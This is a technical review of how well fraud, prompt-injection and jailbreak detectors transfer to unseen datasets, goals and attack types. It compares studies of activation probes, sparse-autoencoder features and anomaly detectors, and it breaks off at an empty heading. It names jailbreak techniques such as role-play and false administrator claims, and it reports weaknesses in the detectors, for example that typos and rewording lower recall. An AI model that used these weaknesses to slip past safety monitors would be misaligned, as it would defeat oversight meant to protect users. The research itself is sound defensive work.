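According to *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), the illicit share in the Elliptic dataset fell from 14.3% in early periods to 5.3% in later ones. The odds that a transaction is illicit, before looking at its features, therefore fell from about 0.167 to 0.056. If missed crimes and false alarms are as harmful as before, the evidence needed to justify an alarm is now about three times as strong. To raise the alarm threshold correctly, an operator must estimate the new share of fraud, and the change helps only if the features still distinguish fraud from normal payments.

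The scarcity of illicit transactions also makes it hard to learn a new pattern or to measure whether a detector has learned it. At step 46 of the Elliptic data, only a handful of the labelled transactions are illicit, so catching one more would raise recall by tens of percentage points. Weber and colleagues retrained their random forest after every test step, assuming the true labels were available immediately, but it still could not reliably catch illicit transactions after the closure. By Maganti's count, the 42 steps before the closure contained more than 4,200 illicit examples, while the next four added only 39.

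In practice, labels arrive later. A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it, and investigators may take months to connect a Bitcoin address to a crime. A six-week delay is about three of Elliptic's time steps, so a detector running at step 46 would have labels only up to step 43. It would be learning from the first transactions after the closure while already failing to catch later illicit ones. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues tested such delays. Invariance methods would be most useful during this gap, because they don't need labels from the new period.

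Fraudsters get feedback much faster, since they notice at once when a platform blocks an order. Tian and colleagues report that voucher abusers responded to checks for shared devices and addresses by using randomised virtual devices and disguising delivery addresses. The researchers' test includes whatever changes abusers made between May and August 2025, but not any response to CATeye itself, because they ran it on past orders.

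## Malicious prompt classifiers tested on held-out datasets

The fraud studies had few distinct domains for invariance methods to compare. Malicious prompts suit the approach better because many research groups have published their own collections. Fomin combined 18 datasets, tested whether a probe trained on most of them works on the rest, and then used standard domain generalisation methods to try to improve its performance on the held-out datasets.

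### The datasets and the probes

The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts ask openly for harmful content, while jailbreaks disguise the request, often as role-play. Others try to extract a secret password or are prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other material the model will process. The benign prompts range from office emails to general knowledge questions. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same password task, which left 17 datasets to hold out one at a time.

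For each prompt, Fomin recorded 4,096 activations (internal values) from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. The probe was a logistic regression trained on these activations. Fomin then repeated the test with three other models.

In cross-validation, the AUC was above 0.99 for every model. On held-out datasets, it was 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. The true gaps may be slightly larger for some models, because Fomin chose the layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets.

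There was no such drop on new prompts from datasets used in training. On the official test sets, which six of the datasets have, the Llama probe's AUC was 0.997. Jayavibhav mixes attacks and benign prompts, and the probe classified 94.5% of its test prompts correctly, compared with 69.1% of all its prompts when the whole dataset was left out of training. On Safeguard, a similar dataset, the difference was only 1.2 points.

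Part of the gap may come from the scale of the scores. The AUC of 0.912 compares scores from 17 probes, one for each held-out dataset, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same thing as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, and an operator cannot tune a threshold for attacks that have not appeared yet. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of another prompt detector, treats tuning for each dataset as a flaw in published tests and applies one threshold to all 16 of its benchmarks. Better thresholds would not solve the whole problem, because the probe's AUC within BIPIA, a collection of injections, was only 0.655.

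### Large differences between held-out datasets

The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on some of the held-out datasets at a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy equals recall on datasets with only malicious prompts, and is the share of prompts the probe did not flag on datasets with only benign ones.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of software tools | 100% | 98.9% |
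| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 100% | 71.4% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, tables and code | 95% | 63.1% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 100% | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 100% | 42.8% |
| Enron | Office emails | 0% | 82.6% |
| Dolly | General questions and instructions | 0% | 99.6% |

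The type of attack doesn't explain these differences. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe's detection rate was more than twice as high on one as on the other. The probe also flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails. With Enron held out, most emails in the training data contained injections, so the probe may have learned to associate emails with attacks.

Results also varied with the model and the position where the probe read activations. The probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, reading activations four positions later raised accuracy on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%.

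Fomin also left out whole categories of attack, which comes closer to testing for new kinds of misuse. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both datasets of such requests were missing from training. On jailbreaks and injections, it fell by no more than one percentage point. This small drop is weak evidence that classifiers can catch new kinds of attack, because accuracy was already low with one dataset missing, and the mixed datasets, which apparently stayed in training, also contain jailbreaks. On LLMail, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were missing too, so training on related attacks can lower accuracy.

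The probe still compares fairly well with ready-made detectors. At a false positive rate of 3.0%, it caught 55.6% of jailbreaks from held-out datasets, compared with 28.9% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard did better on harmful requests, catching 97.4% against the probe's 63.9%. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.4% of jailbreaks, fewer than half as many as Prompt Guard 2, another Meta classifier.

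### Sparse-autoencoder features

To find out what a probe has learned, researchers need features they can interpret. Single activations are a poor choice because each one usually helps to represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This encourages each feature to stand for a single concept, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The one Fomin used for Llama turns 4,096 activations, h, into 131,072 features, z:

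z = σ(W·h + b)

The autoencoder learns W and b during training, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. On average, about 47 features are active at any point in a text.

A probe built on these features multiplies each one's value by a weight and adds up the results. In Fomin's example, a jailbreak asks the model to play ARIA, an AI from a universe without restrictions, and to explain how to make "energetic materials". A feature Fomin labels "toxic roleplay" had a value of 1.62 and a weight of 9.84, so it added 15.9 to the total.

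That explanation leaves out a lot, although it sounds sensible. The ten largest contributions add up to about 60, but the final score of 0.896 corresponds to a total of only about 2.2, so everything else in the probe must have contributed about −57. The third-largest contribution came from a feature for foreign-language or encoded text, although the prompt is in plain English.

Probes using features that are easier to interpret did not reliably transfer better than probes using activations. On Llama, the feature probe had an AUC of 0.838 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for the activation probe. On Gemma, the feature probe did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) cites earlier research in which probes on such features rarely outperformed probes on activations, although distribution shift was one of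 the exceptions.

### The retention score

Fomin's retention score measures how much a feature's weight depends on any single dataset:

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 with all the datasets, 0.76 without the first, 0.84 without the second and 0.02 without the third. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.025, so the retention score is 0.025. The probe relies on this feature almost entirely because of the third dataset. A negative score means that leaving out some dataset reverses the feature's effect.

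Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if its score is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 are shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7. Counting the top 200 features instead of the top 50 also raises the Llama share, from 28% to 43%.

Some shortcuts look like good evidence of an attack. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. A developer who compared these rates in the pooled data would probably have kept all six.

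The score can be too low for useful features and too high for shortcuts. Six of the shortcuts depend on Mosscap, which supplies the password extraction attacks. A feature that detects requests for a secret password could get a low score only because no other dataset has many such requests, even though it is a genuine sign of an attack. A feature that detects a recording or formatting quirk shared by two datasets can keep its weight when either one is left out.

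Stable weights also don't guarantee good predictions on new data. Of the top 200 features on Llama, 179 kept the same sign whichever dataset was left out, and the order of the weights changed little. The probe built on these features still had the lower AUC on held-out datasets, at 0.838.

### Seven remedies

Fomin tried seven ways to improve the probes. The last column gives the change in accuracy across the held-out datasets, in percentage points.

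| Remedy | What it does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | Penalises a representation that reveals the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Gives each dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by size | Partly reduces the influence of large datasets | −0.5 |
| Weighting by category | Balances the categories of attack | −0.8 |
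| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Shortcut removal (Gemma only) | Deletes the 22 features with low retention scores | +0.7 |

None of these changes is nearly large enough to close the gap. They are measured in accuracy and Llama's 8.4-point gap is measured in AUC, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the accuracy gap reached 25 points on one dataset.

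Only DANN, subspace projection and shortcut removal try to remove information about the dataset. Three other methods change the weight given to each dataset or category, and ordinary training already included class balancing. IRM is not among the methods, and Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive. DANN raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA but lowered it by 9 on Mosscap, and Fomin found no setting that both raised overall accuracy and gave stable results across repeated training runs. A better-tuned version might work, but finding it raises the same problem as tuning IRM on Colored MNIST.

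Shortcut removal is the closest of the seven to selecting features that hold across datasets. Its gain of 0.7 points on Gemma is the best in the table, but on Llama, deleting the 14 shortcuts slightly lowered the average AUC across the mixed datasets, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features compensating. For example, if three features all respond to the layout of an email, deleting one loses little because the other two carry the same information.

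Fomin's selection even had an advantage that a developer would lack, since the retention scores came from all the datasets, including those later used for testing. But the test was limited because Fomin looked for shortcuts only among the 50 features with the largest weights and left more than 131,000 others in place. A probe restricted to features with high retention scores would test invariant feature selection more directly, but the study does not include one.

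### Directions for datasets and directions for harm

Fomin proposes that the remedies fail because the activations use partly the same directions to represent whether a prompt is harmful and where it came from. A direction is a set of weights, one for each activation. The probe has one direction, and a prompt's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction.

An example with two activations, a and b, shows why overlap is a problem. Suppose the probe's score is 0.8a + 0.6b, and only a differs between datasets. Deleting a removes the information about which dataset a prompt came from, but it also removes the larger part of the score. If the probe used only b, deleting a would not change its score.

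To measure the overlap, Fomin trained a second classifier to predict each prompt's dataset from its activations and extracted the 16 directions most important to its predictions. They contained 9.2% of the squared length of the probe's direction, compared with about 0.4% for 16 random directions. Deleting them lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting random ones changed it by 0.02 on average. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent, so the deletion mostly moved errors from one dataset to another.

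Some of this overlap probably comes from the benchmark rather than from how language models represent harm. Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from also has to separate many malicious prompts from benign ones. It will therefore learn some of the same directions as a probe for harm.

Single-class datasets also undermine the idea of invariance. The probability that a prompt is malicious is 1 in an all-malicious dataset and 0 in an all-benign one, whatever the prompt's features. If the same feature values occur in both datasets, those features can't have the same relation to the label in both. Using features that reveal nothing about which dataset a prompt came from wouldn't help either. By the inequality from Vuong and colleagues, any classifier's error rates on the two datasets would then add up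 to at least 100%, which is no better than guessing.

Fomin says the evidence is consistent with overlap but does not prove that overlap causes the failures. Fomin also does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets, because deleting the known shortcuts changed almost nothing. *Latent Undertow*, which Fomin co-wrote, describes the probes as learning a mixture of the user's intent and surface traits of the datasets. In the paper's larger collection, all five types of probe flagged more than 97% of the prompts in a held-out dataset of benign conversations involving software tools.

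### Better-matched training examples

Fomin checked whether the gap is an artefact of testing on single-class datasets. The average accuracy gap was still 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is almost entirely malicious, so single-class test sets do not fully explain it. But the probes still learned mainly from single-class datasets, where recognising the dataset is enough to predict the label. The check therefore does not show how well they would do without that shortcut in their training data.

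In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) removed shortcuts of this kind by changing the training examples. They studied AI agents in four simulated applications: banking, office work, the messaging service Slack and travel booking. Detectors are usually trained to distinguish moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. They found that seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text could separate these two kinds of moments with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. A detector could therefore do well on the usual test without using the model's activations or the content of the text.

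For each attack that used one common template, they added the same moment from a conversation without an injection, and harmless text in the attacker's formatting. They also added the attacker's request as plain text, so that the classifier could not infer the label from formatting alone. The table compares the same type of classifier with and without these additions. The figures are medians over six language models. "New" applications are absent from the training data.

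| Share flagged | Familiar apps, usual data | Familiar apps, matched data | New apps, usual data | New apps, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment without the injection | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless text in attack formatting | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

False alarms fell sharply, even in new applications. Detection of plain-text attacks in those applications also fell, from 89% to 58%, partly because scores were lower overall and the threshold stayed at 0.5. Kale and Vishwanath also tried a threshold that flags 1% of normal traffic in the training applications. At that threshold, the share of successful attacks the probe caught in new applications rose from 69% to 82%.

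Choosing better examples seems to have helped more than any of Fomin's remedies, although the two studies measure different things. The improvement also depends on knowing which shortcuts to remove. All the attacks came from one benchmark and used the same templates in training and testing, so the result is better evidence about new applications than about new attacks.

### Other tests from late 2026

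*When Benchmarks Lie* is a workshop paper by a single author at the security company Zenity, which also produced *Latent Undertow*. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) independently tested fifteen available detectors on BIPIA and two AI agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and found similarly uneven results. The table shows the share of injections that four of the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

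| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

The rankings of all the detectors on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost uncorrelated (0.01, where 1 means identical rankings). Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28. False positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, so an operator can learn more from someone else's test about false positives than about detection.

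Liu attributes the pattern to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short, separate prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool output, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack therefore didn't help PIGuard detect it in unfamiliar surrounding text, although only nine of the attacks were new to it. Wang, Wei and colleagues likewise found in *False Sense of Security* that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no text shared between its training data and any of the three, but its developers had trained it on injections in documents and tool output.

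In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a follow-up to Fomin's study, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each prompt, asking the language model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign. They ran the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. On nine held-out datasets of attacks, the average AUC rose by 3.8 points with Llama, 3.2 with Gemma and 0.6 with Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead raised AUC about as much. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the real labels raised recall with Llama from about 31% to 51%, while the meaningless labels lowered it.

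On Gemma, the added text also helped a direction for harm transfer between datasets. David and Fomin computed the direction from all attack datasets but one, then used it to separate the remaining dataset's attacks from benign prompts. The AUC was 0.74 without added text and about 0.93 with it, even when the text was unrelated to classification. This is close to what invariance methods aim for, but it didn't require comparing domains. Llama and Qwen had little room to improve because their directions already transferred with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96.

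None of these studies includes attackers who adapt to the detector, and evading a detector might not take much skill. In *Latent Undertow*, about three ordinary typing errors per prompt lowered a probe's recall from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false positive rate, on datasets the probe had trained on.

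## Jailbreak detectors tested on unseen wording, goals and attack types

In experiments published in September 2025, Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two datasets, one malicious and one benign. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but they missed most harmful requests from other datasets.

The probes were support vector machines that used the last-layer activations of seven language models. For the test on other datasets, the benign training data always came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the malicious training data came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range over the seven models.

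| Malicious training data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Benign Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5% to 30.5% | 12.1% to 43.4% | 12.4% to 20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% to 7.5% | 0.4% to 15.2% | 4.8% to 11.0% |

After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. This may be because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions. A probe can separate the training data by treating questions as malicious, but it will then miss harmful instructions and flag some of Dolly's harmless questions. Larger language models did not help. After training on BeaverTailsEval, the probe caught 29.0% of HarmBench prompts with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 13.0% with the 70-billion-parameter one.

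### Word counts, harmless rewrites and paraphrases

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues compared them with naive Bayes classifiers that only count words and short phrases. The naive Bayes classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, usually above 95%. A high score on familiar data is therefore no evidence that a probe recognises harm. The comparison doesn't prove that the probes use the same words, because two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways.

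In a second experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful terms in the malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious, so a prompt's form was often enough to trigger them.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form as well. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes flagged, with Alpaca as the benign training data.

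| Language model | AdvBench, harmless version | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, harmless version | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The content was harmless before and after paraphrasing, so most of the false alarms must have come from the way the prompts were written. Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the original harmful prompts, which would have shown whether a probe misses a familiar harmful request written in an unfamiliar way. The low detection rates on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that probes might miss such requests, but the prompts in those datasets also differ in what they ask for.

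Individual words also affected the probes' predictions. The harmless prompts in XSTest contain alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Results were similar with other types of classifier and with activations from other layers.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models flagged 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and almost no benign ones. The models could therefore detect requests that the probes missed. The researchers did not try the direct question on the harmless rewrites or on XSTest, so it might cause some of the same false alarms.

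### What training on two datasets leaves open

Each training set paired an all-malicious dataset with an all-benign one, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the dataset, as in Fomin's benchmark. The experiments show what a probe learns from such data, but the activations may still contain a signal that would transfer.

Training on more datasets helps. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Fomin's probe caught about 1.5 times as much of HarmBench as the best probe from Wang and colleagues, and more than twice as much of AdvBench. David and Fomin raised a Llama probe's AUC on held-out HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91 by adding a classification instruction. An instruction just to read the message carefully also helped on HarmBench but lowered the AUC on Mosscap from 0.83 to 0.63. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes recognise harmfulness itself.

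### Why new goals, wording and attack types are different tests

A jailbreak has a goal, such as getting advice on fraud, an attack type, such as role-play, and particular wording. A detector trained on role-play prompts about fraud could succeed in a different way on each kind of test, depending on whether the wording, the goal or the attack type is new.

| What is new in the test | Example | What the detector could still recognise |
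|---|---|---|
| Goal | Role-play about malware | Role-play |
| Wording | The same role-play about fraud, in other sentences | Role-play or the subject of fraud |
| Attack type | A moral argument for giving advice on fraud | The subject of fraud |

A detector that recognises only role-play would still catch role-play attacks with new goals, but it would miss new attack types. One that recognises only the subject of fraud would catch new types of attack if they concerned fraud, but it would miss attacks with other goals. Success on one test is therefore weak evidence of success on the others.

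HarmBench and AdvBench contain direct requests, so Wang and colleagues' test changed goals and wording together and did not cover jailbreak techniques. Three studies with more encouraging results tested new attack types or new goals, but none tested new wording on its own.

### Leaving out one type of jailbreak

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested whether a detector could catch types of jailbreak missing from its training data. They combined 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts from two earlier collections, then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to tell them apart. In ordinary tests with random splits, BERT had an AUC of 0.997 and missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. Classifiers that used only word frequencies had AUCs of up to 0.987.

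For the main test, they trained BERT on data with one type of jailbreak removed, then tested it on that type together with ordinary prompts. They repeated this for each of the five types with enough examples.

| Type left out | AUC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 0.99 | 4% |
| Acting as a superior model | 1.00 | 0% |
| Claiming administrator access | 1.00 | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 0.99 | 4% |
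| Appealing to ethics | 0.99 | 8% |

BERT's accuracy was at least 99% in every case. If about 10% of the test prompts were jailbreaks, as in the combined collections, it flagged at most about 1% of the ordinary prompts.

These results are much better than Wang and colleagues', but the test is easier. The superior-model, administrator and simulation types belong to one broader family, so whenever one of them was left out, the other two stayed in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that this explains the near-perfect scores. Ethical appeals are the most distinct of the five types, and BERT missed more of them than of any other type.

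The types are also not cleanly separated. Hawkins and colleagues labeled most of the jailbreaks by type using classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of the type left out of training probably remained in the training data under another label. A single prompt can also use several techniques.

Finally, the jailbreak types left out of training came from the same sources as the training prompts. Many jailbreaks in these collections mention OpenAI, its policies or ethical guidelines, so a detector could learn this vocabulary from one type and recognise it in another. The study suggests that a detector can catch new techniques in prompts from a familiar source, but jailbreaks from elsewhere might use different vocabulary. Testing the word-frequency classifiers on the left-out types would have helped show how much of the success depended on vocabulary, but Hawkins and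 colleagues ran that test only with BERT.

### Separating a prompt's goal from its framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tried to build a detector that would work for any goal. They describe a prompt as a goal plus a framing, which is the way the request is presented. For example, an attacker can present a harmful goal as part of a film script. Their detector, FrameShield, looks for unusual framings.

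Starting from known jailbreaks and benign prompts, Farzam and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write versions with the same goal and different framings, and versions with the same framing and different goals. Together with plain statements of the goals, this gave 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network to turn a language model's activations into two lists of numbers, g for the goal and f for the framing. Training minimises

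contrastive error + λ₁ · average of (g · f)² + λ₂ · reconstruction error

The contrastive error is low when prompts with the same goal have similar values of g and prompts with the same framing have similar values of f. The second term discourages g and f from carrying the same information, and the third ensures that g and f together can recover the original activations. In domain generalisation terms, each goal acts as a domain, and f is meant to be invariant across goals.

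The separation was only partial. With Llama-3-8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in f and the goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues intentionally allowed some overlap because they expected it to help detection. If the separation were perfect, a detector that used only framing could not tell a harmful film scene from a harmless one.

FrameShield learns what is normal from about 1,200 benign prompts. It rescales f so that benign prompts vary equally in every direction, then drops the r directions that accounted for most of the variation before rescaling. If z_i is the value in direction i, the score is

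s = Σ z_i², summed over the remaining directions i > r

A high score means that the prompt's framing differs from that of benign prompts in ways that benign prompts rarely differ from each other. FrameShield flags scores above the 95th percentile. One version uses the language model's last layer, and another uses whichever layer best separates 125 benign prompts from 125 harmful ones.

To test on unseen goals, Farzam and colleagues divided the prompts by subject, such as fraud or misinformation, and took the benign reference prompts from only some subjects. The table gives the average accuracy over eight language models. JBShield is an earlier detector that also uses activations.

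| Detector | Familiar goals | Unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 67% | not reported |
| FrameShield, last layer | 73% | 72% |
| FrameShield, selected layer | 81% | 74% |

Farzam and colleagues describe the losses as small in most cases. The last-layer version's losses were small on average, but the version that selects a layer lost most of its advantage on unseen goals. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 65% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 59% with Vicuna-13B, though it rose with three other models.

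The comparison has other problems. The figures for familiar goals are identical to those for the whole benchmark, so they may not come from a separate set of prompts with familiar goals. The share of harmful prompts also seems to have changed between tests, which can change accuracy on its own. If F1 was calculated for harmful prompts, the published scores imply that at least 63% of prompts were harmful in one test on unseen goals and at most 38% in another.

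The paper describes the benign reference set as limited to familiar goals but mentions no such limit for other data, so the network that separates goals from framings may have trained on all the goals, including the new ones. GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the prompts for both parts of the test, in similar styles. The study is modest evidence that a detector can handle new goals in familiar framings. It did not test new framings separately.

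### Training without examples of attacks

A detector that never sees jailbreaks in training cannot memorise their wording or technique. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built one for models that accept both images and text. It learns from safe inputs and openly harmful requests, but not from harmful requests that an attacker has disguised. The method has three steps:

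1. Train a linear classifier on each layer of the model to separate 100 safe inputs from 100 harmful ones. Keep the layers where accuracy on test inputs exceeds 90%.
2. For any input, list the probability of harm that each remaining classifier gives. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on these lists for safe inputs only.
3. Flag an input if the autoencoder reconstructs its list badly.

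The score is the squared distance ‖Ŝ − S‖² between the list S and its reconstruction Ŝ. This resembles Layeghy and colleagues' one-class intrusion detector. The method works if a disguised request still leaves some sign of harm in the model's intermediate layers. In the experiments, the classifiers generally gave attacks a lower probability of harm than openly harmful requests, but a higher one than safe inputs.

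Liang and colleagues tested five attacks that alter the text, the image or both. They compared their detector with five earlier ones that also need no attack labels. The table gives the average AUC over the five attacks, with harmless inputs from two datasets.

| Model | Best earlier detector, SEED-Bench | New detector, SEED-Bench | Best earlier detector, MM-Vet2 | New detector, MM-Vet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
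| LLaVA | 0.867 | 0.9999 | 0.807 | 0.980 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.953 | 0.9999 | 0.940 | 0.982 |
| CogVLM | 0.941 | 0.9999 | 0.820 | 0.968 |

The earlier detectors were much less consistent. GradSafe, for example, had an AUC of 1.00 on one attack and 0.06 on another when tested with LLaVA and SEED-Bench. The new method's average AUC fell to between 0.71 and 0.88 without the autoencoder, and below 0.5 when the autoencoder received raw activations instead of the probabilities.

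This is the best evidence in these studies for detecting new types of attack, because all five attacks were absent from training. The harmful requests behind them also came from different datasets than the training requests. But a detector with a high AUC can still lack a usable threshold. Liang and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores on a third harmless dataset. All the attacks scored above it, and the published F1 scores imply that only about 1% to 3% of SEED-Bench inputs did. On MM-Vet2, however, the average score of harmless inputs was also above the threshold, by 43% to 97% depending on the model. Liang and colleagues do not report the false positive rate on MM-Vet2, but it is probably high.

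In this test, unfamiliar harmless inputs were a bigger problem than unfamiliar attacks. An operator could raise the threshold after seeing more kinds of harmless input. Liang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. They also studied only models that accept images, so the results may not apply to text-only jailbreaks.

### Adding structural features by hand

The other detectors in this section mostly learn their own features. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested whether adding hand-designed features helps. They fine-tuned a text encoder to place harmful and benign inputs far apart, then trained a simple classifier on its output. They grouped the harmful training examples into clusters and gave the classifier an input's distance from each cluster. Further versions added features for clusters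 where the classifier often missed attacks, then features for benign clusters and the simpler versions' predictions.

Another method represents each class by the centres of its clusters, called prototypes, and labels an input harmful or benign according to the nearest prototype. It uses no trained classifier on top of the encoder.

Qiu and Li trained on each of four datasets and tested on the other three, which gives 12 transfers. In the two transfers between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, some prompts appeared in both the training and test data, so the table also gives average accuracy without those two transfers.

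| Method | All 12 transfers | Without the 2 overlapping ones | False positive rate, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output only | 70.3% | 66.1% | 47.3% |
| Plus distances to harmful clusters | 70.4% | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| Plus features for missed attacks | 70.8% | 66.6% | 47.7% |
| Plus benign clusters and earlier predictions | 70.0% | 65.7% | 52.3% |
| Prototypes, no trained classifier | 71.9% | 68.0% | 32.6% |

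The added features changed average accuracy by half a percentage point or less. They also did little on familiar data, where the largest gain on three of the datasets was 0.26 points. One reason may be that the distances come from encoder output the classifier already receives, so they add no new information about the prompt.

The prototypes were slightly more accurate than the classifier without added features, mostly because they flagged fewer inputs. They missed 26.1% of harmful inputs, compared with 16.7% for that classifier. Their average AUC was 0.006 higher, so they were hardly better at ranking harmful inputs above benign ones. Almost nine tenths of their advantage in accuracy came from the three transfers that used TomGibbs, a small dataset of multi-turn conversations, for training.

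The four datasets differ in what they label as well as in their attacks. BeaverTails labels a question together with its answer, while WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak label only the prompt. A low transfer score can therefore reflect a different meaning of "harmful" as well as unfamiliar content. Qiu and Li did not select features for stability across datasets, so their results count against the particular additions they tested, not against invariant features in general.

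### Recognising that an attack method is new

An operator may also want to know whether attackers have started using a new method, even if the detector still catches some of their prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) looks for new methods in a stream of attack prompts instead of judging each prompt alone.

The main detector measures how far a new prompt's activations lie from the typical activations of each known method. For each method, it then calculates p, roughly the share of the method's known prompts that lie at least as far away. A small p means the prompt is unusual for that method. The detector averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each method, takes the lowest average, and raises an alarm if this stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. Because it uses the lowest average, it reacts only when the recent prompts don't fit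 any single known method.

This detector recognised 45.8% of unseen methods. Another, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, recognised 64.8%, but earlier prompts can still influence it after attackers change methods. Qian and colleagues prove that the main detector needs only a short run of prompts to recognise a new method that is well separated from every known one. A method that resembles a known one is harder to recognise as new, although an ordinary jailbreak detector may catch it more easily.

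They also used the alarms to send all later prompts in the stream for stricter review. When added to two existing jailbreak detectors, this caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. They assumed the stream contained only attacks, but most real traffic is harmless, so an operator would first need a way to pick out suspicious users or prompts.

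## Learning from a few examples of the new attack

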